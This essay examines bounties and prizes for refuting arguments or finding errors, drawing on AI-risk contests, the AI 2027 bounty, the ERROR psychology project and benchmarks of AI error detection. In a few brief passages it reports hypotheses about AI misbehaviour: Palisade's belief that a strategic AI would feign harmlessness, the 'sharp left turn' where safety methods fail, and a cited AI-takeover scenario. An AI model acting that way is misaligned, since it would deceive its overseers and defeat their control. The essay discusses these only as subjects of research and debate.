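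Beckstead thought Carlsmith's probabilities were fairly reasonable, if perhaps a little low overall, and said he would probably change his own figure if someone convinced him that Carlsmith's should be much higher or lower. He wrote that existing reviews of Carlsmith's report had been helpful to varying degrees but would not have won large prizes, which suggests that the fund wanted more than useful objections.

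The competition was due to close on 23 December 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added to the announcement that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid. The fund had offered such large prizes partly to test a common complaint, that experts could easily explain what is wrong with speculation about AI but can't be bothered to. The test was never finished, so we don't know whether sums that large would have produced arguments good enough to change the fund's position.

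### Six winners and unchanged judges

Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest from March to May 2023. It accepted essays first published on or after 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund announced its competition, so people could enter work they had written for the earlier prizes.

Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, judges gave each essay up to ten points on each of two criteria. The first, weighted at 67%, was whether the essay uncovered considerations that changed their beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. The second, weighted at 33%, was how well it clarified the concepts that such beliefs depend on. An essay that got full marks for clarity but didn't change the judges' beliefs could therefore score at most 3.3 out of 10. Judges were not separately told to score accuracy, although a judge who spotted an error would presumably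 have found the essay less persuasive. They could also give a long essay fewer points because it was harder to engage with.

The contest drew 135 entries and awarded six prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. The total was $225,000, or about $1,700 per entry. One of the top prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an argument about interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill them within a few decades, they would see less point in saving, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest. Interest rates were not high enough to suggest that investors expected this, so either investors were wrong or that kind of AI was a long way off. The other top prize went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI's abilities after which methods for keeping it safe stop working.

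When a reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft, who had announced the winners, replied that the organisation did not have a single view and that the judges' views had not collectively moved "a ton". Schukraft added that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their worldview, so it was no surprise that the winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges were. The choice of winners therefore did not show which way the judges' views had moved.

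The arguments may have been weak, or the judges may have been stubborn. The judges may also have already known the main arguments, in which case their probabilities should not have changed much. A contest can be worth running even if it will probably change very little. Suppose Open Philanthropy thought that a very good essay would redirect $3 million, and that each dollar would do twice as much good in its new use. Spending $225,000 would then make sense if the chance of getting such an essay was above 7.5%.

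Many readers were puzzled by the choices. Some thought it was obvious that markets did not expect AGI, and that this showed only that investors hadn't thought about it. Matthew Barnett replied that it is useful to test even an obvious theory by working out what it predicts. But he doubted this prediction, because good news about AI might also make people keener to invest, which would push interest rates down. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written a rebuttal before the contest ended, regretted not entering it. Progress since then fits the rebuttal fairly well, because nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would improve.

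Bates's essay on uncertainty won $25,000, though its 1.6% estimate came largely from a questionable way of averaging. Commenters had pointed out the problem before the award, and some were surprised that the essay won. The judges may have valued its account of how widely the risk could vary. Even so, a prize for changing minds can go to work with a checkable flaw while the person who finds the flaw gets nothing.

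Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and that another panel could reasonably have chosen different ones. The judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, which is sensible but makes the results hard for others to use. Mowshowitz complained that nobody could tell which points the judges had found useful and which they had dismissed, and expected most of the effort to be wasted as a result.

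Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was not one of the contest's 135 entries. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, although it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later work. So the criticism it valued most came from a research project that was already under way when the contest began.

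### Errors and changed minds on one price list

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, offers $100 on its *About Us* page to anyone who finds an error in its work. It offers at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds on an important forecast, if the change would have led them to write the scenario substantially differently. It also offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario and invites anyone who disagrees with a forecast to bet on it.

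An alternative scenario therefore earns the same as 25 errors. It takes much longer to write, and it could be useful even if it refuted nothing in AI 2027. The authors named three works as examples of the quality they wanted, including *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. The payment for an error, by contrast, is the same whether it is a wrong date in a footnote or a fault that changes the main forecast.

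titotal received $500. In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo described the sum as a sign of appreciation and said that they were awarding it under the bounty programme for three mistakes. One was the graph that did not match the model, and another was the argument from release dates. The last was an inconsistency between their forecasts for RE-Bench and for time horizons. A fuller reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, describes the money as a payment for titotal's efforts in pointing out bugs and mistakes. At the advertised price, $500 would buy five errors, but the forecasters gave a round sum without pricing each mistake.

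The sponsors gave the award even though they said, when announcing it, that titotal's criticisms were not strong enough to move their overall median significantly. They later edited that reply to say that a significant change was plausible.

The forecasters also set the payment before they knew how much the critique was worth. They had not yet looked closely at its section on how AI speeds up research, and thought they probably never would, because it mostly concerned an older version of the model. But that section contained the clue to the faulty interpolation, and fixing it later moved the median by about nine months. If they had based the payment on each error's effect, they would have had to wait for that result.

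It is unclear whether the critique eventually met the terms for a changed mind, because the forecasters had not said how many months' change would count. The corrections that titotal and Johnson prompted moved the median with Lifland's settings by more than two years. A critic could say that a forecast of late 2029 calls for a substantially different story from a forecast of 2027. The forecasters could answer that they still considered 2027 a serious possibility, and that their median was never the reason they chose that year.

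The money may have had little to do with titotal's decision to write the critique. If it took 50 hours, $500 comes to $10 an hour, much less than a physicist could earn elsewhere. A small bounty may still encourage critics to report errors they have already found, or show that the sponsor welcomes criticism, but it probably won't persuade many people to start a long investigation.

Palisade Research asked for less work, offering to pay for evidence for and against 21 of its beliefs about AI. bwr posted the offer on the Effective Altruism Forum. One belief was that an AI capable of strategy would try to look harmless whether or not it was. For each belief, Palisade would pay at least $20 for the best evidence in favour and at least $20 for the best evidence against. It would also give between 4 and 20 bonuses of $50 for especially strong evidence, bringing the total to between $1,040 and $1,840.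 Each person could receive at most $500.

An entry needed only a link and a sentence explaining how the evidence applied, so someone who already knew the right paper could earn $20 in a few minutes, but no one would run a new experiment for that amount. Palisade preferred empirical research to pure argument and decided at its own discretion which evidence was best. It offered the same amount for evidence on either side, so unlike a contest for challenges, it did not favour critics over supporters. But the best evidence against a belief may still be weak, so paying for it does not mean that anyone has changed their mind. Nobody commented under the forum post, though people could also reply in the document that listed the beliefs.

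### Paying for errors in psychology

Malte Elson, the psychologist who leads ERROR, likes to cite a spreadsheet mistake in economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that European governments used to support cuts in public spending. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to reproduce its results for a class assignment. He found that a key calculation left out five of the 20 countries Reinhart and Rogoff had meant to include.

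Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that Elson thinks this mistake and two others made the conclusions weaker than they had seemed. Reinhart and Rogoff provided their data and admitted the errors, but maintained that their overall conclusion was sound. Anyone with the spreadsheet could confirm in minutes that five countries were missing, but nobody had a particular reason to look. Elson thinks science should not have to depend on a student's homework to find such errors.

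Elson, Ian Hussey and Arslan started ERROR in February 2024, modelling it on the bug bounties that software companies pay hackers who report security holes. They choose highly cited psychology papers published since 2015 and ask the authors for permission to check them. They then pay an expert up to 1,000 Swiss francs to examine the data, code and text, even if the expert finds nothing wrong. The expert gets a bonus for any errors found, up to 2,500 francs for the most serious, such as one that leads to a retraction. Errors include mistakes in code, conclusions that the statistics do not support and inaccurate citations. These correspond roughly to miscalculations, invalid steps and misread sources.

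The authors receive 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. This gives them a small reward for careful work and makes a review less threatening. The project itself decides how severe each finding is, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, so neither the reviewer nor the authors can set the size of the bonus. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, someone from ERROR first assesses the reviewer's report and sends it to the authors, who can defend themselves. The project then recommends a response, from correcting small mistakes to retracting the paper.

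ERROR has 250,000 francs for a planned 100 reviews over four years. If every reviewer got the full fee, a paper without errors would cost 1,500 francs to review, and one with the most serious kind of error would cost 3,750. The budget would then cover 100 papers only if at most 44 earned the top bonus, which would leave almost nothing for smaller bonuses or other costs. A sponsor who pays more for more serious errors can't know the total cost in advance.

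### What the first reviews found

The first review covered a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel on how to set up experiments that measure people's ability to hold back a response. Wessel, who had known Elson at college, chose a paper he had written alone so that no former student would have to answer for its mistakes. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford University, checked 10% of the studies in the paper's literature review. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that he found a coding mistake in one figure, studies the search had missed and numbers Wessel had copied incorrectly. None of these affected the results, and the journal's editor decided they did not need a correction.

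Wessel then asked his trainees to check all the studies again. They found more mistakes but also made new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same mistake somewhere and so never noticed it. The review had worked well and the paper had held up, but Wessel used a simulation to estimate a 96% chance that his data still contained at least one error, according to Nature.

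In January 2025, ERROR (2025) announced a more serious result from another review, in which Will Lowe found a major error affecting a core conclusion of a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues. The paper had linked the disproportionate use of lethal force by police to racial bias in the surrounding region. ERROR recommended seeking a correction. Hehman discussed the finding publicly, and other researchers praised his response.

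Elson gave an update in July 2025, in a message that the statistician Andrew Gelman published as *The ERROR project*. The project had completed four reviews, while an even pace would have required about 35 by then. Only the review of Hehman's paper had found a major error. Four papers are far too few to estimate the rate of major errors, and one in four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 80%.

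Needing authors' consent slows ERROR down. By August 2024, it had selected 134 papers, but only 17 authors had agreed to a review. Many did not reply, and others no longer had the data or could not share it for legal reasons. Consent could also bias the results. If 30% of highly cited papers contained a major error, and those papers' authors were half as likely as others to agree to a review, only about 18% of the reviewed papers would contain one. ERROR can't simply drop the requirement, because it usually needs the authors to supply the data and code.

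Reviewers are also hard to find. They must understand the methods, perhaps better than the authors did, and have no conflict of interest. Many people with the right skills are doctoral students or recent PhD graduates, and they may worry about offending senior researchers who could affect their careers. A fee of 1,000 francs does not remove that risk. Hussey has started teaching a master's course on finding errors, partly so that more people can do the work.

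One reader of Gelman's blog worried that authors could plant mistakes and split the bonus with a friend who reports them. Arslan replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. Elson added that a planted mistake would pay only if the paper later became influential enough for ERROR to select it, and that planting one for a few thousand francs would be a bad trade.

Whether ERROR is worth its cost depends on what would have happened without it. *ERЯOR*, a 2026 talk by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, says the losses from undetected errors include grants for further research that builds on a flawed result, and better ideas that nobody pursued because of it. These losses could be much larger than the fees, but they are much harder to measure. If correcting one paper stops a funder from spending 300,000 francs on research that builds on its mistake, that alone would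 pay for the whole project, but the correction may save nothing if everyone has already stopped relying on the paper.

### A researcher who pays for his own mistakes

Before ERROR, Arslan had tried paying people to find errors in his own papers. He had set up an anonymous form for criticism, which received only one submission, but it was useful. Arslan (2018) announced the bounty after several people had found mistakes in his work, and admitted there were probably more nobody had noticed.

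Arslan, in *Bug Bounty Program*, sets out the prices, with a total budget of €2,500:

- **A typo or a missing citation:** a beer, if he and the finder ever meet.
- **A coding error that changes a number in the paper but no conclusion:** €50.
- **A better statistical method that leads to a different conclusion:** €100.
- **A coding error that changes a conclusion:** €200, or €400 if it is the main conclusion in the abstract.

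Pointing out a better method earns a critic only half as much as finding a coding error, even if both change the same conclusion. Arslan says he based the prices on how serious each kind of mistake is and how objectively he thinks people can establish it. A missing citation can be a bad omission, for example, but he kept the payment low so that neither side would be tempted into a long argument. Bauer, who offers a similar bounty, avoids such arguments by paying only for objective errors, not matters of opinion or interpretation.

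The scheme has cost Arslan very little. In *Mistakes*, Arslan lists one cash payment, of €10 in 2021. The psychologist Steve Gangestad had noticed that a robustness check, an extra analysis to see whether a result holds up, accidentally left out a term. Arslan corrected the error within 11 days, the numbers changed only slightly, and the money went to charity.

Arslan found a more important error himself, in a 2023 paper he wrote with Elson, Hussey and another colleague. Its measure of how fragmented psychologists' choice of tests had become was wrong, and correcting it changed one of the paper's conclusions. The reward on his list for this kind of error is €200, but nobody had claimed it.

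### Why the results are hard to compare

Errors are easier to confirm than changed minds. Other people can rerun the corrected AI 2027 model or read Lowe's review, whereas the main evidence of how much Open Philanthropy's judges changed their minds is what one of their colleagues wrote afterwards. But the sponsors asked very different questions, so their results are weak evidence that paying for errors works better than paying for changed minds. A psychology paper comes with data and makes claims about something that has already happened. Open Philanthropy asked about the arrival and dangers of AGI, and would probably have struggled to get a decisive answer under any rules.

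We can't infer much about the effect of money from the amounts offered, either. Open Philanthropy offered dozens of times as much as Arslan and received many more submissions, but it also had a large audience that was already arguing about AI. Gangestad had criticised Arslan's work before there was a bounty, so the €10 may have made no difference. To measure the effect of the money, a sponsor could offer bounties on a random half of a set of similar reports and count the confirmed errors in both halves, but none of these schemes did that.

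A small number of reported errors also does not show that few exist, because people may not have looked for them. Two people can estimate how many remain by checking the same work separately. Suppose one finds eight errors and the other finds six, including four that the first also found. The second person found half of the first person's errors, so they probably found about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 12. Together the two found ten, leaving about two. This works only if every error is equally easy to spot. If some are hard for anyone to see, more will remain than the estimate suggests, as Wessel feared when he thought he and his trainee might have made the same mistake.

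Results from 2018 or 2024 may also be a poor guide to what a bounty would produce now. Arslan found his most recent error with the help of two AI models, Opus 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, after a colleague's question made him wonder about an old analysis. If such models make searching for mistakes cheap, a sponsor could receive far more reports for the same money, and checking which are right could become the larger expense.

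## How should a paid refutation be worded and judged?

A sponsor needs a way to tell right reports from wrong ones, and critics need a way to hold the sponsor to its promise. Both depend on the distinction between what the parties to a deal can observe and what an outsider, such as a court, can verify, which the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore used in their work on contracts. Suppose you hire a band for a wedding and promise a bonus if they play with feeling. You and the band may know that they did, but they couldn't prove it to a judge, so you could keep the money. A bonus for playing until midnight is safer for the band, because any guest can say when the music stopped.

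A promise to pay for a "good objection" has the same problem as the bonus for feeling. Even if the sponsor privately thinks an objection is good, the critic can't prove it to anyone else, and a critic who expects this may never start. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), about the work for which Hart and Bengt Holmström shared the economics prize, explains that people who can't spell out everything in advance can agree on who will decide if they disagree. Whoever has that right gains bargaining power, and the other side has less reason to put in effort. So a sponsor who wants serious criticism should define a good objection narrowly enough for an outsider to recognise one, and let an outsider decide.

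### Two prizes that ended in court

In 2021 Mike Lindell, the head of the bedding company MyPillow, offered $5 million to anyone who could prove that data he presented at a symposium did not come from the November 2020 election. According to the law firm Fredrikson, the rules required proof "to a 100% degree of certainty". Robert Zeidman, a software developer, examined 11 files and reported that none contained recordings of network traffic from the election. The contest's judges rejected his claim, but three arbitrators awarded him the money and a district court confirmed the award.

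In July 2025 a federal appeals court reversed it. ABA Journal's *MyPillow CEO doesn't have to pay $5M* reports that the court held that the arbitrators had imposed terms that were not in the contest rules. Both sides had agreed that the rules were unambiguous, but the arbitrators and the appeals court read them differently.

In Germany in 2011, the biologist Stefan Lanka, who denies that measles is caused by a virus, offered €100,000 for proof that the virus exists. A doctor, David Bardens, sent him six studies, but Lanka judged them himself and rejected them. The Independent reported in 2015 that a district court had no doubt that the virus exists and ordered Lanka to pay. A higher court later overturned that ruling. Full Fact's *A German court did not rule that the measles virus doesn’t exist* explains that the dispute was about whether the proof had to be in a single publication.

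### What the terms have to settle

The terms should first specify which version of the text a critic must refute, because authors revise their work. Carlsmith's report now includes notes from May 2022 that put the risk above 10%, while the calculation in the same document still gives about 5%. A critic who refuted the 5% estimate could be told that the author had since changed it. The report also states its premises twice, in slightly different words, so the terms should specify which wording to use.

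Critics should also have to quote the sentence they are attacking. Otherwise they may refute something the author never said, as the critic who misread Carlsmith's 80% did. MiroMind pays $100 for each verified mistake in its AI research assistant's answers, and its rules, *What counts as a wrong answer*, require the exact wrong sentence, the right answer and a link to a source. The quotation needs a maximum length, or a critic could paste in a whole chapter and claim credit for any mistake in it. *FLAWS* (2025), a test of how well AI models find errors in papers, prevents this by limiting each model to ten short excerpts, ranked by importance.

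MiroMind accepts three classes of flaw, which are factual errors, references that do not exist or do not support the claim, and reasoning errors. It excludes opinions and predictions. Its most common dispute over reasoning is whether the AI made a mistake or the user asked an unclear question. Suppose someone asks how long a bus journey takes, and the AI adds up the weekday times correctly when the person meant Sunday. The company would call that a problem with the question, because every step follows and only an unspecified assumption is wrong. It would pay if the AI had added 20 minutes to 30 and got 60. A sponsor can apply the same rule to an argument. If every step holds on one reasonable reading, the argument is valid on that reading, even if it is poorly worded.

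A sponsor could pay people to find ambiguities in its terms for a week before the main bounty opens. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, already pays $25 to $100 for faults found in contracts it has drafted but not yet filed. Kalshi's *Contract Draft Bug Bounty Program* gives the example of a contract on who will win a reality show that doesn't say what happens if the show is cancelled. Rewording a draft is much easier than settling a dispute between people who have already placed bets.

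The terms should specify the proof required for each class of flaw: a counterexample for an invalid step, a corrected calculation for a miscalculation, and the relevant passage for a misread source. If they just say "proof", a sponsor can keep asking for more, and nobody could meet Lindell's standard of complete certainty on a question about the world. For calculations that use random numbers, the terms should also fix the number of runs and the starting point of the random numbers, because results can vary. The AI 2027 model, for example, gives slightly different medians each time it runs. AI answers can also change from one attempt to the next, so MiroMind tries at least ten times to reproduce a reported error. If it can't, the critic has 14 days to send more information.

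The test of materiality needs a numerical threshold, such as one percentage point. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used AI to look for mistakes in published AI papers, counted a mistake as substantive if it could change some results, alter how people interpret the findings, or confuse a typical reader in a non-obvious way. That definition works for sorting many mistakes, but two people with $500 at stake could argue at length about what confuses a typical reader.

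An author can always repair an invalid step by adding a premise, so if every repair cancelled the payment, critics would never be paid for finding invalid steps. A simple rule is to let the author rely on any premise already in the text, and to pay the critic if the repair needs a new premise.

MiroMind and Kalshi pay only the first person to report a mistake. This stops them from paying twice for the same mistake, but a critic who is told that a mistake was already known can't check this unless the sponsor keeps a dated public list of reports. Sponsors also have to state in the terms how they count mistakes, since one faulty formula can produce ten wrong numbers. It is probably fairest to count by correction, so that if one change fixes all ten numbers, they count as one mistake.

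Someone other than the author should judge. Kalshi keeps "sole discretion" over whether to pay and how much. That can work for a company that regularly drafts new contracts, because users would stop helping if it cheated them. A sponsor who offers one prize has less to lose by cheating a critic. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on a similar scheme, recommends publishing accepted and rejected reports with the reasons for each decision. This would save critics time and show whether the judge was consistent.

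### Sample terms for Carlsmith's argument

A sponsor who wanted to test Carlsmith's six-premise argument could offer these terms:

1. The text is Carlsmith's 2021 report, including the notes from May 2022. If two passages word a premise differently, the wording beside its probability counts.
2. A critic quotes one passage of up to 100 words and alleges an invalid step, a miscalculation or a misread source.
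3. The critic supplies a counterexample that fits the passage's own words, a calculation that the judge can rerun, or the passage that the report misreads.
4. A miscalculation is material if correcting it, while leaving the other figures alone, moves the product of the six probabilities by more than one percentage point. An invalid step or misread source is material if the report gives no other reason for a premise that depends on it.
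5. The author may answer by pointing to a premise already in the report. Adding a new premise does not cancel the payment.
6. The first critic to report a material flaw gets $500. Mistakes that a single correction would fix count as one. Points that the report concedes earn nothing.
7. The sponsor pays $50 for a phrase with two reasonable readings, if some case would satisfy a premise on one reading but not on the other.
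8. The judge works for neither the author nor the sponsor, publishes reasons within 30 days and earns the same fee whatever the decision.

Carlsmith's multiplication is correct, so an example of a paid submission needs an invented mistake. Suppose a revised edition raised the third and fifth probabilities from 40% to 50% and gave the product of all six as 10%, and the sponsor adopted that edition as its text. A critic quotes the sentence and multiplies:

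65% × 80% × 50% × 65% × 50% × 95% ≈ 8%

The difference is two percentage points, so the critic gets $500. The exact quotation matters because, if the sentence had called 10% an overall estimate, the author could have replied that it included a point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. Carlsmith suggested adding that much to the original 5%.

The submission that fails concerns a real inconsistency. Carlsmith's three-premise version drops the premise about strong incentives and merges the last three. Its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to about 4.6%. But the three premises are true whenever all six original premises are true, so the shorter version can't be less likely than the original, which has a probability of 5.1%. The critic is right, and a judge could confirm it in a few minutes. The judge still refuses the claim because the flaw is not material. A change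 of about 0.6 percentage points would remove the inconsistency, and Carlsmith rounds both totals to about 5%.

A submission about the fourth premise is a borderline case. The premise requires AI systems to cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them, but gives no period except the 2070 deadline. A critic argues that $25 billion a year for 40 years would count, and that the probability should therefore be 80% instead of 65%. With the other figures unchanged, this raises the total by more than a percentage point, to 6.3%.

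The author replies that counting slow losses would make the fifth premise less likely, because in the extra cases AI systems do a lot of damage over the years but never come close to disempowering everyone. If none of these cases leads to disempowerment, the fifth probability falls from 40% to 32.5% and the total is 5.1% again. Term 4 requires the judge to leave the other figures unchanged, which seems to favour the critic. But the 80% is the critic's own estimate and does not correct a miscalculation. The judge should refuse the $500 and pay $50 for the ambiguity. The sponsor should then rewrite term 4, because it makes little sense to hold the fifth probability fixed when it depends on what the fourth premise means.

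### What a critic can expect to earn

A critic's expected gain is

*F* + *pB* − *C*

where *F* is a base fee that the critic gets regardless of the result, *p* is the chance of winning the bounty *B*, and *C* is the cost of the work. If refuting an argument takes 40 hours, an illustrative figure, a certain $500 pays $12.50 an hour. But the critic can't be certain of winning. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the text contains a material flaw, a 70% chance that the critic finds it if it does, an 80% chance that nobody else reports it first, and a 90% chance that the judge agrees. Then *p* is about 15%, and the expected payment is $76, or less than $2 an hour.

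For a critic whose time is worth $50 an hour, the work costs $2,000. Without a base fee, the bounty would have to be about $13,200 to cover that on average. A base fee of $1,600 and a bounty of $3,000 would also cover it, at about the same expected cost to the sponsor. Few people can afford to work for a week with an 85% chance of earning nothing, so the second offer should attract more critics. It also fits Holmström's result, described in the Nobel Prize's summary, that the harder it is to judge someone's effort from the outcome, the less their pay should depend on the outcome. Effort is hard to judge here because a critic can search carefully for a week and find nothing if the argument has no flaw.

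The expected pay is much higher for someone who has already noticed a flaw. Writing it up might take two hours, and the chance of being first and convincing the judge is 72%, so a $500 bounty works out to an expected $180 an hour. A sponsor could therefore pay a base fee to a few reviewers it has chosen, as ERROR does, and offer a small bounty to anyone who has already spotted a flaw. Offering the base fee to everyone would be a mistake, because people could collect it without doing any work.

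### What false reports cost the sponsor

Suppose a sponsor receives 100 reports, five of which are right, and a judge spends two hours on each at $50 an hour. The sponsor pays $2,500 in bounties and $10,000 for judging. Halving the bounty would save $1,250, while halving the number of false reports would save $4,750.

AI makes this problem worse. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) had GPT-5.5 look for errors in psychology papers for about 30 cents per paper. At that price, someone could profit from submitting claims with only a one in 1,000 chance of winning $500.

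The curl project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 for this reason. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that the project had received 20 reports since the start of the year, including seven within 16 hours. LWN describes what Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, tried first. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people did little good because they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but the reports kept coming.

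GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, kept its bounty but changed the rules in July 2026. It now limits how many reports people can send until they have a good enough record, with newcomers allowed up to four. It also replaced payment ranges with fixed sums, from $250 for a minor security flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, because ranges left researchers unsure what to expect and made more work for its staff. People who have found, for example, one critical flaw or seven minor ones can qualify for a private programme that pays $1,000 to more than $30,000, which rewards them for sending better reports rather than more of them.

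A sponsor with one argument to test may never see the same critic twice, so track records would help it less. It could ask for a $20 deposit and return it only if the report is right. Sending a report would then be worthwhile only if it had at least about a 4% chance of winning $500, which should discourage most people from sending whatever an AI produces. The deposit might also put off some good critics who don't trust the judge, which is another reason to publish earlier decisions.

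### How well do AI models find errors?

Sponsors can also use AI to look for errors, but AI models did this badly in 2025. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a test built from 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21.1% of the known errors (its recall), and 6.1% of its reports matched a known error (its precision). Models rarely found the same errors again when they repeated the task.

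*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reported higher detection rates a year later, using the part of SPOT that covers faulty equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the 29 errors with a single request. Google's tool, which uses the same model but examines parts of each paper separately, found 89.7%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 21.1%, because the 2025 test covered many other kinds of error and was graded more strictly. In one paper, Gemini accepted a false claim when given a single request, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

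In other tests, researchers plant errors in papers so that they know what to look for. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Litvak planted 100 in ten psychology papers.

| Test | Errors to find | Best system found | False alarms by that system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* | 91 real errors of many kinds | 21.1% | 94% of reports matched no known error |
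| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real errors in equations and proofs | 89.7% | Not reported |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted errors | 70.6% | 2.8% of reports on unaltered papers |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted errors | 81.1% | 13% of reports on unaltered papers |
| Litvak | 100 planted errors | 71% | Not measured |

The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the type of error. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%, but 30% of the mathematical errors that the leading systems reported in astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those they reported in machine-learning papers. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) reports that an AI judge reviewed 379 findings from a separate tool's reference checks and rated 14% true, 60% false and 26% uncertain. Many of the false findings arose because the tool had to search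 for papers by title alone.

Citation errors were also the hardest planted errors to find. On the astrophysics papers, the best system caught 46.7% of them, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. The best system was required to open each cited paper, while another could have downloaded the papers but never did. A sponsor who wants AI to look for misread sources should therefore supply the sources and require the system to read them.

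Litvak's results suggest that AI may be less useful for finding unstated premises. Between them, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a careful reader would expect to see, in one case the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. An unstated premise is also missing from the text. But the systems caught other omissions, and newer models may do better.

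Running several models is cheap, but checking their comments takes a long time. In Litvak's test, the five best-scoring runs of general-purpose models together cost about $1.16 per paper and produced about 230 comments on each paper. At ten minutes a comment, a person would need about 38 hours to check them all, though many probably overlap. A second model can remove some false alarms first, as in *To Err Is Human*. The sponsor could then publish the confirmed errors before opening the bounty, so that it pays people only for what the models missed.

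Someone still has to judge the difficult cases. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a test with planted errors that include circular reasoning and conclusions that don't follow. The test's makers checked 40 of these errors by hand and judged 33 to be real, two not to be errors, and five to be ambiguous. If even planted errors are ambiguous one time in eight, a judge should expect plenty of borderline claims from critics.

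### Do bounties draw critics away from the important premises?

The main objection to paying only for checkable flaws is that critics will look for those flaws instead of examining disputed premises. In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs that involve several tasks, some of which are harder to measure than others. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, for example, they may spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking. A critic with 40 hours to spend on Carlsmith's report could compare its footnotes with their sources or think about whether people would contain an AI system that was seeking power. Only checking the footnotes could earn the bounty, but thinking about containment could lead the critic to lower the report's fifth probability from 40% to 20%, which would halve the total risk.

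A materiality test helps by ensuring that critics aren't paid for finding trivial mistakes. It can also direct them to the evidence for an important premise, if that evidence includes a calculation or a source. But it doesn't help with a premise that rests on judgement, as the fifth premise largely does.

Holmström and Milgrom's remedy was to weaken the link between pay and measured results, and in some cases to pay a fixed salary. A sponsor could pay someone a fixed $5,000 to write the strongest case against the fifth premise, whether or not it changed anyone's mind. The writer would have no reason to flatter the judges or avoid the hard parts. They might also not try very hard, so the sponsor would have to choose someone with a good record. A fixed fee seems a better use of money than extending a bounty to questions that no judge can settle.

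Defenders of bounties can also reply that checkable flaws sometimes lead to the important premises, as Thorstad's bank robbery example did. A small bounty also may not redirect much effort, because the critics who care most about the fifth premise are unlikely to stop working on it for $12.50 an hour. The objection is much stronger against a sponsor who offers $100,000 for checkable flaws and nothing for other work.

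An unclaimed bounty can also mislead the public, because people may take it as evidence that the argument is sound. In Lanka's case, Full Fact found people on Facebook claiming that a German court had ruled that the measles virus does not exist, when the court had only considered the terms of the reward.

An unclaimed prize is some evidence that an argument has no material flaw. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that it has one. The unclaimed prize should lower your estimate to 44% if critics had a 20% chance of finding and reporting an existing flaw, and to 9% if they had a 90% chance. A sponsor who announces that nobody has won should therefore also say how many people tried and how long they spent.
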